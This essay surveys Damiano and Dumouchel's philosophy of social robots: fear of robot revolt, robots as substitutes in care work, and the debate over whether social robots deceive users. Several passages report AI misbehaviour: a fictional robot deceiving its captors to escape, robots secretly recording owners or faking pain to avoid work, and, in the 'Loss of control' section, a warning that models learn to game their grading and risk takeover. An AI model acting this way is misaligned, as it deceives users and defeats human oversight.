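# Luisa Damiano's critique of fear and replacement stories about robots

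## Luisa Damiano, social robots and the stories of revolt and replacement

Luisa Damiano is an Italian philosopher of science who writes about social robots, which are built to interact with people as partners, for example in care, teaching or companionship. In their book *Living with Robots*, she and the Canadian philosopher Paul Dumouchel argue that people should see these machines neither as servants nor as rivals that will replace us. They also reject the common charge that social robots deceive their users, and they want ethicists to study robots case by case, during design, instead of applying a fixed code from outside.

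Damiano is full professor of logic and philosophy of science at IULM University in Milan. She taught at the University of Messina from 2015 to 2021, and since 2011 she has coordinated a research group on the "sciences of the artificial", the attempt to understand life and mind by building models of them. Her work with Dumouchel began in Japan around 2007. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas (2025), in *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel*, that she had applied to join him as a postdoctoral researcher on empathy, but a government grant required a slightly different topic. They coined the term "artificial empathy" and got the grant. Dumouchel says they use the term for a research process, a way of studying how people relate to robots and the ethical questions that come up, and not for a trait of the robot. For nearly two years they visited robotics laboratories almost every month. The machines often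 broke down, and Dumouchel remembers researchers explaining that a robot didn't want to work that day.

Seuil published the book in French in 2016, Harvard University Press in English in 2017, and Raffaello Cortina in Italian in 2019, in Damiano's own translation. Damiano and Dumouchel wrote it jointly, so its arguments belong to both. They also planned a later article together, *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (Damiano and Dumouchel 2018), but divided the writing. Damiano wrote the introduction, the first section (on how roboticists use anthropomorphism) and the part on synthetic ethics, their name for the case-by-case approach. Dumouchel wrote the abstract, the section on emotion and coordination, and the argument against blanket condemnation of social robots.

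### What makes a robot social

In her part of the article, Damiano says that social robotics aims to build machines that users will treat as interlocutors rather than instruments, in jobs such as coaching, therapy, information and entertainment. These robots need social presence, the capacity to give users the sense of being with someone. To create it, designers rely on anthropomorphism, the habit of treating or describing a non-human thing as if it had human traits, feelings or intentions. Psychologists long regarded this habit as an error typical of small children.

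A robot's appearance can prompt people to treat it socially, and so can movement that seems to come from the machine itself. Damiano thinks movement matters more. People are inclined to interact socially with an object that coordinates its movements with theirs, even if it resembles no living thing, whereas a robot that looks very human but moves badly puts them off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori conjectured that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the resemblance is nearly perfect and people suddenly recoil. He called this the uncanny valley. Damiano and Dumouchel attribute it to the mismatch between appearance and movement.

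Damiano uses three robots to mark out the range:

- Paro looks like a baby seal and has only limited social abilities. It responds to its name and to stroking, and carers use it with elderly people and with children, much as they might use a therapy dog.
- Jibo does not look like a person or an animal, but its social performance is sophisticated enough that users anthropomorphise it anyway.
- Affetto combines a human appearance with a high level of social skill.

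With all three kinds, she reports, users tend to put the robot somewhere between their usual categories, neither alive nor not alive.

Other definitions put more weight on independence and the body. Bianchini and Datteri (2020), in *Paul Dumouchel e Luisa Damiano, Vivere con i robot*, define a social robot as an autonomous artefact that interacts with people or other agents according to a role. Dumouchel reserves the word "robot" for physical objects that move in space and can change their surroundings, so a phone app does not qualify. This restriction is important when discussing AI in general.

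### Where the fear of revolt comes from

The book begins with what robots stand for in different cultures. Gilbert, Heritier and Vignon (2022) quote the opening pages of the French edition in *Le grand entretien avec Paul Dumouchel*. In those pages, Dumouchel and Damiano observe that the enemy in films like *The Matrix* and *Terminator* is technology itself, "the system", rather than any particular robot, and that nobody made it happen. They associate this picture with a view of technology as alienation and loss of identity, and contrast it with Japan, where they say robots represent the triumph of individuality. If similar machines inspire dread in one place and affection in another, the dread can't simply be a response to the machines. Still, a few films are a small sample of a culture. The reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine (*Living with Robots, by Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano*)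 finds the comparison compelling but wants to know why the Western picture developed in the West and not elsewhere.

Dumouchel and Damiano next discuss the play that gave robots their name, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* of 1920, in which artificial workers rise up and destroy humanity. Čapek's robots are biochemical, almost perfect copies of people, and they work as secretaries, postmen and factory hands. Dumouchel and Damiano see in them a remnant of a human hierarchy, in which the masters regard those below them as a different species that only looks human. Damiano returns to the play in the introduction to the 2018 article. Rossum, the manufacturer, made beings capable of social life and then tried to treat them as "animated instruments", but he failed because they had been subjects from the start. Social roboticists, she writes, are trying to do the opposite, because they start from mechanical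 objects and want them to play the part of subjects.

In the preface to the English edition, Dumouchel and Damiano read Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* in a similar way. A technology magnate keeps Ava, a humanoid robot, locked in his house and brings in a young programmer to test her. She wins the programmer's sympathy, escapes and leaves him trapped. Dumouchel and Damiano see this as a story of human captivity and abuse, in which a prisoner's escape from a cruel jailer can be explained without a special theory of machines. Many viewers take the film as a warning about artificial intelligence, as does Paura in *L'ambiguo confine tra l'uomo e l'artificio* (2019), a review of the Italian edition. He sees Ava as a machine that deceives its masters to escape their control, and connects her with the warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark about superintelligence.

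These readings trace the fear of revolt to a contradiction in what people want from robots. People want robots to act by themselves, since a machine that needs constant instruction saves little work, but they also want complete obedience. They can't fully have both, because a robot that can decide how to carry out a task can also decide to do something its owner did not want. Each gain in usefulness therefore looks to the owner like a step towards disobedience.

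Speaking for himself in the 2022 interview, Dumouchel said more bluntly that we do not have autonomous machines because we do not want them. We want technical slaves. Nobody would like an autopilot to divert a flight to a destination it had chosen. If he is right, engineers have so far settled the conflict in favour of obedience. This is awkward for a book that recommends partnership, and Paura presses the point by saying that people want robots to be servants, not companions or friends. He thinks the buyer of a voice assistant enjoys coming home to a servile voice that his partner and children would never supply. He offers no survey to support this claim about demand, but it identifies a real obstacle, because showing people that a wish is contradictory does not make them give it up.

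The contradictory wish is probably not the only source of the fear either, since someone who never wanted a slave could still feel threatened by human-like robots. In her section of the 2018 article, Damiano reports that users can find very human-like robots menacing, especially when the robots seem able to outperform people or act autonomously. The psychologist Francesco Ferrari and his colleagues call this a threat to distinctiveness, in which people feel less sure that humans are unique as the line between people and machines blurs.

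Dumouchel and Damiano reject both pictures of robots that come from the contradictory wish, "docile minions" and "invincible rivals". They also decline to speculate about the far future. In *Artificial Empathy*, a summary of the book, they say that nobody yet knows how social robots will change society, because people will understand the changes only while living through them. This is a reason to doubt both confident predictions of revolt and confident reassurance.

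### Standing in for someone

They call the robots they have in mind "substitutes". DeLancey (2018), in a review also titled *Living with Robots*, lists the marks of a substitute: it has no single purpose, is present to the people around it, and has some autonomy and some authority.

Authority is the surprising item on the list, and Baron explains in *Living with Robots by Paul Dumouchel & Luisa Damiano* (2019) why it belongs there. A receptionist must be able to ask a visitor to wait, and a child-minder must be able to tell a child to stop. If the child thinks the robot is only reciting a script, the child will treat the instruction as a suggestion. Presence means a body in the room, since people deal with each other mainly face to face and a body can act as well as talk. Autonomy lets the robot cope when someone interrupts it or behaves oddly. Paura notes that a robot a human operator steers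 remotely is no substitute, because it makes no choices.

A substitute can do a job without replacing the person who holds it. A substitute teacher, for example, takes a class for a week with real authority over the pupils, but the job still belongs to the teacher who is ill. Dumouchel and Damiano make a related point about coordination, the way people keep adjusting to one another without a fixed script. Many technical objects narrow that capacity. An automatic door, for instance, leaves nothing to negotiate. In a passage that Gilbert and colleagues quote, Dumouchel and Damiano write that substitutes are meant to join in human coordination and imitate it. In their summary of the book, they add that designers typically intend today's social robots to support human operators, not replace them, but concede that researchers are exploring more significant roles.

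The distinction is weaker than it looks, because a stand-in can become permanent and nothing in the four marks prevents it. A robot with presence, autonomy, authority and no fixed purpose would be better suited to taking over a carer's whole job than a machine that only lifts patients. The authors seem to recognise this, as they write in the French edition that substitutes can be rivals or allies just as other people can, and are inevitably both. So they reject the idea of an invincible rival but accept that substitutes can be ordinary rivals.

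Existing substitutes are also hard to find. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that Paro is close to being a glorified teddy bear. Kaspar, a robot that therapists use with autistic children, is only semi-autonomous and takes instructions from a person or a computer. Much of the argument therefore depends on machines that engineers have yet to build, even though its authors avoid speculating about the future.

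### Robots and care jobs

Employers decide whom to hire, so designers' intentions do not determine what happens to jobs. Dumouchel accepts this. He told Huby and Ervas that a fully automatic machine disempowers workers, while one that works well only with a competent human partner gives them more power. He thinks the current trend is towards disempowerment and calls it a political and economic choice. He also mentions that in some settings, such as exercise after a stroke, patients often respond better to a robot than to a human trainer. A hospital manager could easily take that as a reason to employ fewer trainers.

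The most relevant evidence comes from Japanese nursing homes. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka asked whether homes that adopt robots end up with fewer staff. Growing or well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to hire, which would distort a simple comparison, so the economists used regional differences in robot subsidies. These subsidies make adoption more likely for reasons that should have little to do with how a particular home is run. They found that adoption increased employment, through more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and that homes had less trouble keeping staff. The monthly wages of regular nurses fell, which the economists thought consistent with a lighter workload.

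In a later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), the same three economists followed facilities over time and distinguished between types of robot. Employment and retention again rose with robot adoption, most clearly among non-regular care workers and with monitoring robots.

This is decent evidence against the assumption that a robot in a care home puts a carer out of work, but much weaker evidence for Damiano and Dumouchel's particular claim. A monitoring system that alerts staff when a resident leaves the bed has no authority and little social presence, so it is not a substitute in their sense. Japan is also short of care workers, and a home that can't fill its posts has little reason to cut them. The same machines might have a different effect where labour is plentiful and budgets are tight. The growth in flexible contracts and the fall in nurses' pay also suggest that counting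 jobs misses part of what matters to workers.

### Loss of control

The argument about revolt has a more basic limit, which is that explaining where a fear comes from does not show that the fear is false. People may have learned to dread robots from stories about slaves and masters, and robots might still be dangerous for some unrelated reason. Present warnings about AI rest on other reasons. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. That could go wrong even if nobody mistreats the machine and it has no desire for freedom.

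Damiano and Dumouchel were writing about physical robots that share a room with their users, so their reading of *R.U.R.* and *Ex Machina* should not be taken as a reply to Christiano. Their book distinguishes social agents from the invisible algorithms in complex systems that choose for themselves what to do, and they say those algorithms raise ethical and political questions. Their case against the revolt story works best against the version they chose, in which a humanlike servant turns on a cruel master.

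## The objection that social robots deceive

Critics call it deception when a person who lives with a social robot thinks it cares about them and it doesn't. The robot's makers may be wronging that person even if the robot is docile and puts nobody out of work. Critics disagree about whether anyone has to intend the deception, and about whether it is wrong in itself or only when it hurts somebody.

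### Sparrow's robot dogs

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, wrote about Aibo, a plastic robot dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Some researchers had suggested that such machines could comfort lonely old people. Sparrow accepts that they might. He expects some owners to love their robots, and he thinks a warm, furry one might relax people as a live animal does. He objects to what the comfort depends on:

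1. Robot pets imitate emotion but experience nothing, and this will remain so for the foreseeable future.
2. The value of loving a pet depends on what the pet is. A dog can share an experience with its owner and be glad when she comes home.
3. An owner can therefore get the main benefits from a robot only if she believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it loves her back.
4. That belief is false, and people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world as it is.
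5. Anyone who supplies a robot pet hoping or expecting that its owner will treat it like a real one does her a wrong.

Sparrow calls the owner's mistake foolish, but reserves the charge of unethical conduct for the people who design and sell the robot. To support this charge, he imagines putting elderly grandparents into a virtual reality machine, where they seem to go dancing and skiing while they lie in a drab nursing-home room. They might be overjoyed, and might want to stay even after learning the truth, but he thinks few people would find this an acceptable way to treat them.

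He does not object to people treating a robot dog as a toy, much as they would treat a television or a spinning top. His argument also would not apply to a robot with a real personality, if engineers built one. He concedes in a footnote that a robot pet could give people something to talk about with each other, as live pets do, which requires no delusion.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it attributes an unconscious false belief to owners. He admits that they know they have bought a machine, so he infers the delusion from their affection. If an owner says she knows her dog is a robot and loves it as she would a real one, he concludes that she must unconsciously believe something false. This is hard to test, because nothing she says about her beliefs could count against it. People also grow attached to film characters while knowing that they don't exist.

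### What older people are owed

Four years later, Sparrow returned to the subject with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. A false belief can't satisfy that wish, however pleasant it is. They conclude that a robot that makes someone happy through such a belief harms her. They also argue that anyone who intends the deception fails to respect her, because they treat her as an object to manipulate, even if they aim to make her happy.

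The Sparrows' second argument is about money. Staff account for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities, so the Sparrows expect managers to use robots to replace people, whatever the designers intended. For many frail people, the only regular company is whoever washes them or cleans the room. This argument doesn't depend on deception, and it would apply equally to a cleaning robot that nobody mistakes for a friend. The Japanese nursing-home studies are some evidence against the prediction that robots will replace staff, though more staff need not mean more conversation.

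The Sparrows allow machines that help a carer lift or turn a patient, as long as staff hours don't fall. They propose to test every other use by having a representative group of older people question roboticists and their critics at length and then vote, with human care among the options. They expect most of the proposed uses to fail. The test is more permissive than Sparrow's earlier position that the virtual reality machine was wrong even for grandparents who chose it. If well-informed older people voted for robot companions, the Sparrows would have to accept the result or explain why this choice didn't count.

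An obvious reply is that human carers can be cold or insincere too. In a later paper on aged care, Sparrow grants that carers do not always treat older people with respect and recognition, but he says people widely see it as a moral failing when they don't.

### Turkle on pretend empathy

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, has studied how people respond to what she calls "relational artifacts", objects that declare caring intentions. Her essay *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, published in After Babel, traces this work from Tamagotchis, digital creatures in plastic eggs that prompt their owners to feed them, through Furbies and Aibo to Paro, the robot seal. Her version of the objection is the bluntest. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, quotes her as saying in 2010 that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love", though she allows that simulated thinking might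 be real thinking.

Turkle says that robots press our "Darwinian buttons". People evolved to respond to eye contact and to things that follow them around, so a machine that does both can make them feel that an attachment is mutual when only the person is capable of attachment. The French psychiatrist Serge Tisseron similarly complains of "programmed illusions", a phrase that draws attention to the people who wrote the program.

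Turkle's 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy* is about chatbots. In an article with the same title, Cooperman (2026) quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". Turkle contrasts this with naming a car, where the owner projects a personality onto an object that makes no claims. A chatbot has no body, so it is not a robot in Dumouchel's sense, but Turkle's point applies equally to a robot that talks. It is less clear whether it applies to Paro, which never says "I" but does respond to its name.

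Turkle also predicts that people will withdraw from one another. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reported her view that people had found "the pleasures of companionship without the demands of friendship". In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, Hayes (2026) quotes a stronger claim, that "we start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". Friends are often inconvenient, so they will do badly by this standard. Turkle thinks the convenience is itself a loss because there is no intimacy without vulnerability, as she told CNN in remarks that MIT News reproduces.

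The Sparrows noticed that designers face a related problem: a robot companion that its owner can switch off makes no real demands on her and so can't hold her interest for long, but one that she can't switch off loses most of its advantage over a dog. This conflict resembles the contradictory wish behind the fear of a robot revolt.

Turkle's prediction and her claim about simulated love could each be true without the other. Someone with no illusions about a robot might still prefer it to people because it is less trouble, and someone who thinks the robot loves her might see her friends as often as before. Evidence about loneliness is therefore relevant to the prediction but can't show whether simulated love is a fraud.

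### Deception that nobody intended

Roboticists can reply that they never meant to fool anyone. Paro's makers wanted a soothing object that would remind people of a pet, and the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that deception requires creating a false belief on purpose.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write on robot ethics, argued in 2021 that deception does not require an intention to deceive. They focus on whoever ends up with the false belief. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of the inedible monarch, though the viceroy does not intend to mislead them. Some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls that manufacturers designed as children's toys. Some residents come to believe the doll is a real baby, and will even give up their own bed for it. The Sharkeys say a robot likewise deceives a person who comes to believe that it understands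 or loves them, whatever its programmers intended.

The Sharkeys judge such deception by whether it does harm. They think a robot can be harmless fun, and they accept evidence that Paro improves the well-being of vulnerable people. But they worry about two kinds of harm. People who think a robot cares about them may neglect their friends, or tell it secrets that a company can use to sell them things. People may also overestimate how well a robot understands the world and give it jobs it can't do. A robot minding a child, for example, might not be able to tell whether the child is using scissors for a craft project or about to put them in a toaster. The Sharkeys would make manufacturers prove their case, as drug companies must, and would prohibit robots in the care of babies, young children and vulnerable older people until someone shows a benefit.

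This version can be tested in principle, but some of the evidence is weak. Leaving babies with robots as an experiment would be unethical, so the Sharkeys cite Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers". The children and monkeys had almost no one to care for them, so these cases are a strong reason not to replace parents with robots, but they provide little evidence about the effects of spending an hour a day with one.

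### Danaher's three kinds

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, thinks the debate has run different things together. He sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- **The outside world.** A diagnostic robot gives a patient a false picture of her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need.
- **A capacity the robot lacks.** A robot appears to look at its user but can't see anything.
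- **A capacity the robot hides.** A robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Danaher says a robot's lies about the outside world raise no special problem, because the ordinary rules about lying cover them. More surprisingly, he argues that a robot's displays of feeling are usually not deceptive. We can't inspect a partner's feelings directly, so we go by behaviour, and Danaher thinks we should judge robots by the same standard. If a robot acts lovingly, consistently and in a wide range of situations, its user has the same kind of evidence that she has about a person. He leaves open what feelings are. He also denies that biology should override the behavioural evidence, since some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody calls their affection fake.

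The standard is demanding, since painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a robot with a few affectionate gestures has, on his view, an incomplete kind of affection. A critic could also say that robots differ from partners because we know an engineer may have written a robot's whimper to get a reaction, which seems a good reason to discount it.

Danaher is much harsher about robots' hidden capacities. Companion robots invite the trust that people give to family and friends, so a company that uses one to spy on its owner exploits a relationship, which he calls betrayal. He notes the irony that only a genuine relationship can be betrayed. Turkle could not call the spying a betrayal, though she could still object to it as an invasion of privacy.

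Andres Rosero and colleagues tested public reactions to the three kinds of deception in a survey that Brewer Gillham describes in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024). Each of the 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a robot carer tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In the second, a housekeeping robot films a visitor without her knowledge. In the third, a shop robot falsely complains of pain while moving furniture, so a person asks someone else to take its place.

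Participants disapproved most strongly of the secret filming. They also thought it the most deceptive, and most of them said that nothing could justify it. They approved most strongly of the lie to the patient about her husband, because it spared her pain. They rated that lie and the false complaint of pain as moderately deceptive, but disapproved more of the complaint, and about half of those who read that story called it unjustifiable. They tended to blame developers or owners for the lies they found unacceptable.

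These answers support Danaher's view that hiding capacities is the worst kind of deception, but many participants were evidently less tolerant of displays of feeling than he is. But the stories differ in more than the kind of deception, since the lie to the patient is kind and the complaint of pain gets the robot out of work. Participants were also judging strangers in a short text, and might react differently to a robot in their own home.

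### Levels of deception, and consent

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) offer designers a scale based on what a system claims about itself.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
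| 1 | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that adds "I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2 | Human likeness and aims of its own | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3 | A lasting self with feelings | A system that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die" | Rare emergencies |

The scale measures claims, which gives odd results. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is placed at the top level, alongside Replika, a companion chatbot that tells its users it loves and misses them. If the vacuum cleaner adds that it was only joking and can't love anything, it drops back to level 1. The Sharkeys' test would distinguish the vacuum cleaner from Replika, because the vacuum cleaner's claim is unlikely to harm anyone.

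Babel and colleagues want explicit consent at every level, through a conversation about the system's methods and risks instead of a clause in a user agreement. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that information is enough. They cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a menial task. The participants knew they could stop at any time, yet nearly half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected.

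The machine influenced those participants even though they did not overestimate how much it understood. This suggests that a robot can have a troubling influence on people who believe nothing false about it. Berzuk and colleagues compare the makers of social robots to bars. Bars have a legal duty to look after their customers because they profit from selling something that weakens judgement, and makers who use social cues to lower users' guard may owe them a similar duty.

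### Which robots each version condemns

Turkle's claim about simulated love and Tisseron's phrase both apply to any robot that displays feeling, and so to nearly all social robots, since designers use such displays to create social presence. Sparrow's argument is almost as broad. It doesn't cover toys, but it applies to any robot whose makers intend or expect owners to love it as they would a living companion.

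The other versions condemn only some robots, or some uses of them. The Sharkeys object to robots that do harm, and Danaher mainly to robots that conceal what they can do. The Sparrows' argument about staffing applies where a robot replaces human company. Damiano and Dumouchel deny that emotion is a private inner state that a display could misrepresent, a reply aimed mainly at the broad versions. Even if they are right about emotion, a robot that looks away while filming its owner still deceives her.

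## The reply that emotion is coordination between partners

The reply to the charge of deception first appeared in Dumouchel's part of *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, and Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, developed it together. It has four steps:

1. People who talk about a thing as if it had moods or intentions are usually managing their dealings with it. They need not believe anything false.
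2. Critics who call a robot's emotion fake assume that a real emotion is a private event inside someone and that an expression is its outward sign. This picture comes from Descartes.
3. Emotions are better understood as moments that stand out while partners adjust to one another.
4. The useful question is therefore whether robots and people can adjust to one another in this way, not whether robots have feelings.

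If this is right, expressions are not reports of inner feelings, so a robot's friendly noise can't be a false report.

### The temperamental jigsaw

If a friend lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental", he is telling you to go gently, and that he is worried about your work more than about his saw. He doesn't mean that the saw has moods. Dumouchel argues that a full list of the saw's quirks would not serve the same purpose. A list would give you instructions to follow, much as a program governs a machine, whereas your friend's remark shows that he trusts you to find out for yourself when to be careful.

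Dumouchel says something similar about a driver who complains that her car breaks down on purpose. The car is no longer a dependable mechanism, and she now has to deal with it as something that acts up for reasons of its own, though she doesn't think it hates her. Other people are the most familiar things that behave this way, so she talks about the car as she would about a person. Dumouchel connects this habit with the ability of very young infants, described by the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen, to coordinate with others without attributing beliefs to them.

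This is a good reply to Sparrow, who infers from owners' affection that they unconsciously hold a false belief. But the man with the jigsaw knows what a jigsaw is, and some robot users may be less sure what they are dealing with. Dumouchel accepts that treating things this way often leads people to form beliefs about the things' minds, some of them false. So affectionate talk is poor evidence that owners are deluded, but they may still be.

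### What Descartes has to do with it

In Dumouchel's account, Descartes held that the body produces emotions and the mind experiences them directly, so a felt emotion is always genuine. Its expression is less reliable, since people can hide what they feel or pretend to feel something they don't. An expression is true only if it matches the feeling inside.

Dumouchel finds the same scheme in Turkle's contrast between simulated thinking and simulated feeling. In this scheme, if thought is computation, it can run on any suitable material, so a machine might really think. But emotion requires the right kind of interior, which robots lack, so any emotion they express is false, however they behave.

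He is probably right about the resemblance, but a view isn't wrong because Descartes held something like it. One can also think that emotions are felt without thinking that they are sealed off from other people. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a thesis on emotion-recognition technology, holds that there is something it is like to have an emotion, and that this sets emotions apart from purely cognitive states. Prégent also describes emotions as central to relationships and often shaped by social practices. A critic of robots could accept all of that without believing in an immaterial soul, and still say that Paro feels nothing.

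### Emotion as a relation

Damiano and Dumouchel replace the inner event with affective coordination, the process by which partners' expressions shape how each is inclined to act towards the other. Game theorists study how people with a common interest coordinate their actions, but they take the common interest for granted and never ask "who do you want to play with?" Damiano and Dumouchel think affect settles that question. Your manner towards me partly determines my attitude to you, which shows in my manner and partly determines your attitude to me. We usually don't notice the gestures and tones of voice involved, and we couldn't run the process deliberately, because our intentions towards each other result from it.

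On this view, an emotion is a moment in the partners' coordination that stands out. For example, the partners may reach a stable point, their attitudes may suddenly reverse, or one may be unable to work out what the other intends. The reviewer in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this with fear. Other people may mirror someone's fear, offer reassurance or be amused, and their reactions can strengthen or weaken it.

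Damiano and Dumouchel compare having an emotion to being taller than someone. John is the one who is taller, but only in relation to someone else. Sadness likewise belongs to a particular person, but that person can't have it independently of others, even if nobody else caused it. On their view, an emotion results from the partners' expressions, whereas it is usually thought to cause them.

### The affective loop

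Damiano and Dumouchel think some roboticists already work with this idea without stating it. One group of designers tries to build detailed models of animal or human emotion into robots, which is extremely difficult. Another gives robots expressions with no emotional mechanism behind them, and the results are not credible. A third, growing group aims for an "affective loop", in which the robot detects the user's expression and answers with one that fits, the user responds, and the robot adjusts again. As this repeats, the user gradually becomes more involved. The most advanced of these robots do have internal mechanisms for generating emotions, but engineers base them only loosely on animals or invent them.

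Damiano and Dumouchel judge such robots by two tests that Damiano had earlier developed with colleagues for machines that model living things. A model passes the behaviour test if it acts like the original, whatever mechanism it uses. It passes the organisation test if it also works the way the original does, according to a relevant scientific theory. Whether a robot passes depends on what one takes the original to be.

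Suppose a care-home resident is upset because her daughter has just left, and a carer puts a robot seal on her lap. The resident strokes it, and it lifts its head and coos. She slows her hand and starts talking to it, and it coos again. After a few minutes she no longer wants to go and look for her daughter.

| | Emotion as an inner event | Emotion as coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Where the emotion is | In the resident, who is sad and then calmer | In the exchange between her and the robot |
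| What the coo is | A sign of affection with no affection behind it | A move that changes what she is inclined to do |
| Test of behaviour | Partial pass: the robot acts a little like a fond animal | Partial pass: the exchange goes a little like one with a pet |
| Test of organisation | Fail: the robot has no animal-like emotional system | Partial pass: some of the mutual adjustment is there |

The last cell is the doubtful one, because coordination is supposed to change both partners, and Damiano and Dumouchel say only that robots change their users' readiness to act and "sometimes" their own, depending on the machine. If the seal would react in exactly the same way to the next person who holds it, only the resident has changed, and by their own definition this is at most half of an emotional exchange. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that such exchanges are narrow and rigid but maintain that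 they are genuine.

Damiano and Dumouchel also regard coordination with a robot and coordination with a person as different phenomena, and they warn against confusing the two. A resident makes this mistake if she thinks the seal is fond of her in the way her daughter is. So even if their account of emotion is right, a user can still be deceived about what sort of partner she has.

Turkle is the only critic they name in the 2020 article's closing section on ethics. They also discuss the Sharkeys in the 2018 article, but they don't cite the Sparrows in either. The reply would probably not satisfy the Sparrows. Someone who wants to be loved, not merely to feel loved, presumably wants a partner who will worry about her when she isn't there, and redefining emotion doesn't give her one.

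### DeLancey's objections

DeLancey opens his review with Stacey, a program that calls him every day to sell him holidays. It simulates dropping the phone and laughing nervously so that he will take it for a person. He thinks Damiano and Dumouchel have sided with Stacey.

DeLancey first points out that everyone knows people feign emotions, and that we even pay some of them to do it. We can tell because the display doesn't fit what they feel and do at other times. Dumouchel's earlier idea that "sincerity is consistency" gives Damiano and Dumouchel a partial answer. A salesman's warmth is insincere if it vanishes when the customer declines to buy. This covers the part of DeLancey's test that concerns behaviour, but it works poorly for a nephew who is consistently charming to his aunt for thirty years because he wants her house.

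DeLancey also points out that people have emotions when they are alone. He could be terrified by a flood, or sad that a tree he loved had fallen down. He also imagines seeing two men, each alone, one angry and one happy, and using what he saw to decide how to deal with each of them. The emotions must therefore exist before any coordination begins. The comparison with height partly answers this objection, because John is still taller than Louise after she leaves the room, and a man can still be angry about a quarrel that ended an hour ago. It doesn't help with the flood, which involves no second agent.

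Damiano and Dumouchel concede that their concept excludes some of what people ordinarily call emotions and includes some things they don't. They see this as a strength, since everyday intuitions are a poor guide to physics and may be no better a guide to emotion. Scientists can redefine a word, but the critics were using it in the ordinary sense. When Turkle says that a robot has no feelings, she means the kind a person can have alone during a flood. Damiano and Dumouchel agree with her on this point, since they say that machines probably can't have emotions in the private, inner sense.

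DeLancey's objection about toys starts from a passage in the book that compares living with emotive robots to a child's relationship with a stuffed animal. DeLancey reasons that a dog's emotions are enough to earn it some moral respect. If having an emotion only means taking part in a relation, and a stuffed toy can take part, then we owe the toy respect too, which is absurd. In the 2020 article, Damiano and Dumouchel argue that stuffed toys, like comfort food, only regulate a person's emotions, whereas a robot can respond to that person's expressions with its own.

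That deals with the toy, but DeLancey could repeat the argument with a robot seal, which does respond. Damiano and Dumouchel could then say that taking part in coordination doesn't by itself earn respect, and that a dog deserves it because it can suffer. This is sensible, but it makes inner feeling morally important again.

His last worry is that companies will sell robots that smile at their owners, praise them constantly, and persuade some of them to neglect other people and spend their money on the robot. He says the right response is to point out that these robots don't have the emotions they fake, but the book rules out that response. He overstates the difficulty, because we can object to exploitation without mentioning fake feelings, as we do with slot machines. Damiano and Dumouchel could also say that a robot's affection is inconsistent with how readily it drains its owner's savings.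 But neither article works this out, and people immediately understand the warning "it doesn't care about you".

### What a successful robot can prove

Bianchini and Datteri are more sympathetic. They see good reasons to use social robots in experiments on how people interact, but they are less convinced that robots can show what emotions are. Perhaps we can explain a successful exchange between a person and a robot only by supposing that some affective mechanism connects them. But researchers have to decide what "affective" means before they give that explanation, and the explanation could succeed under several definitions. Similarly, someone who attributes a mind to a machine can still be a dualist or a materialist.

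The two tests support this. The robot seal did better on organisation under the coordination view because that view changed what the seal had to reproduce, so its better score is not evidence for the view. Damiano and Dumouchel reply in effect that researchers can study coordination without first settling the theory. That is reasonable advice for a laboratory, but the critics can still keep their own account of emotion.

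### Coeckelbergh's route

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh reaches a similar conclusion without redefining emotion. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, he answers the Sparrows by name and divides the charge of deception into three claims: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

He says that robots have no intentions and that their designers usually just want people to accept the robots. Robot emotions may well be unreal in the sense of being artificial, but people enjoy responding to artificial characters in films and games, and nobody thinks this is scandalous. If "unreal" means that the emotions don't express a true inner self, he replies that the ideal of expressing such a self is modern and Romantic, and that Buddhist and other Eastern traditions do without one.

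He also questions the Sparrows' claim that we have a duty to see the world as it is. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to treat only the first appearance as real. He adds that it is paternalistic for a philosopher to tell contented users that their experience is an illusion. He suggests that we may come to ask whether a robot's emotional responses are appropriate to the situation, instead of whether they are authentic.

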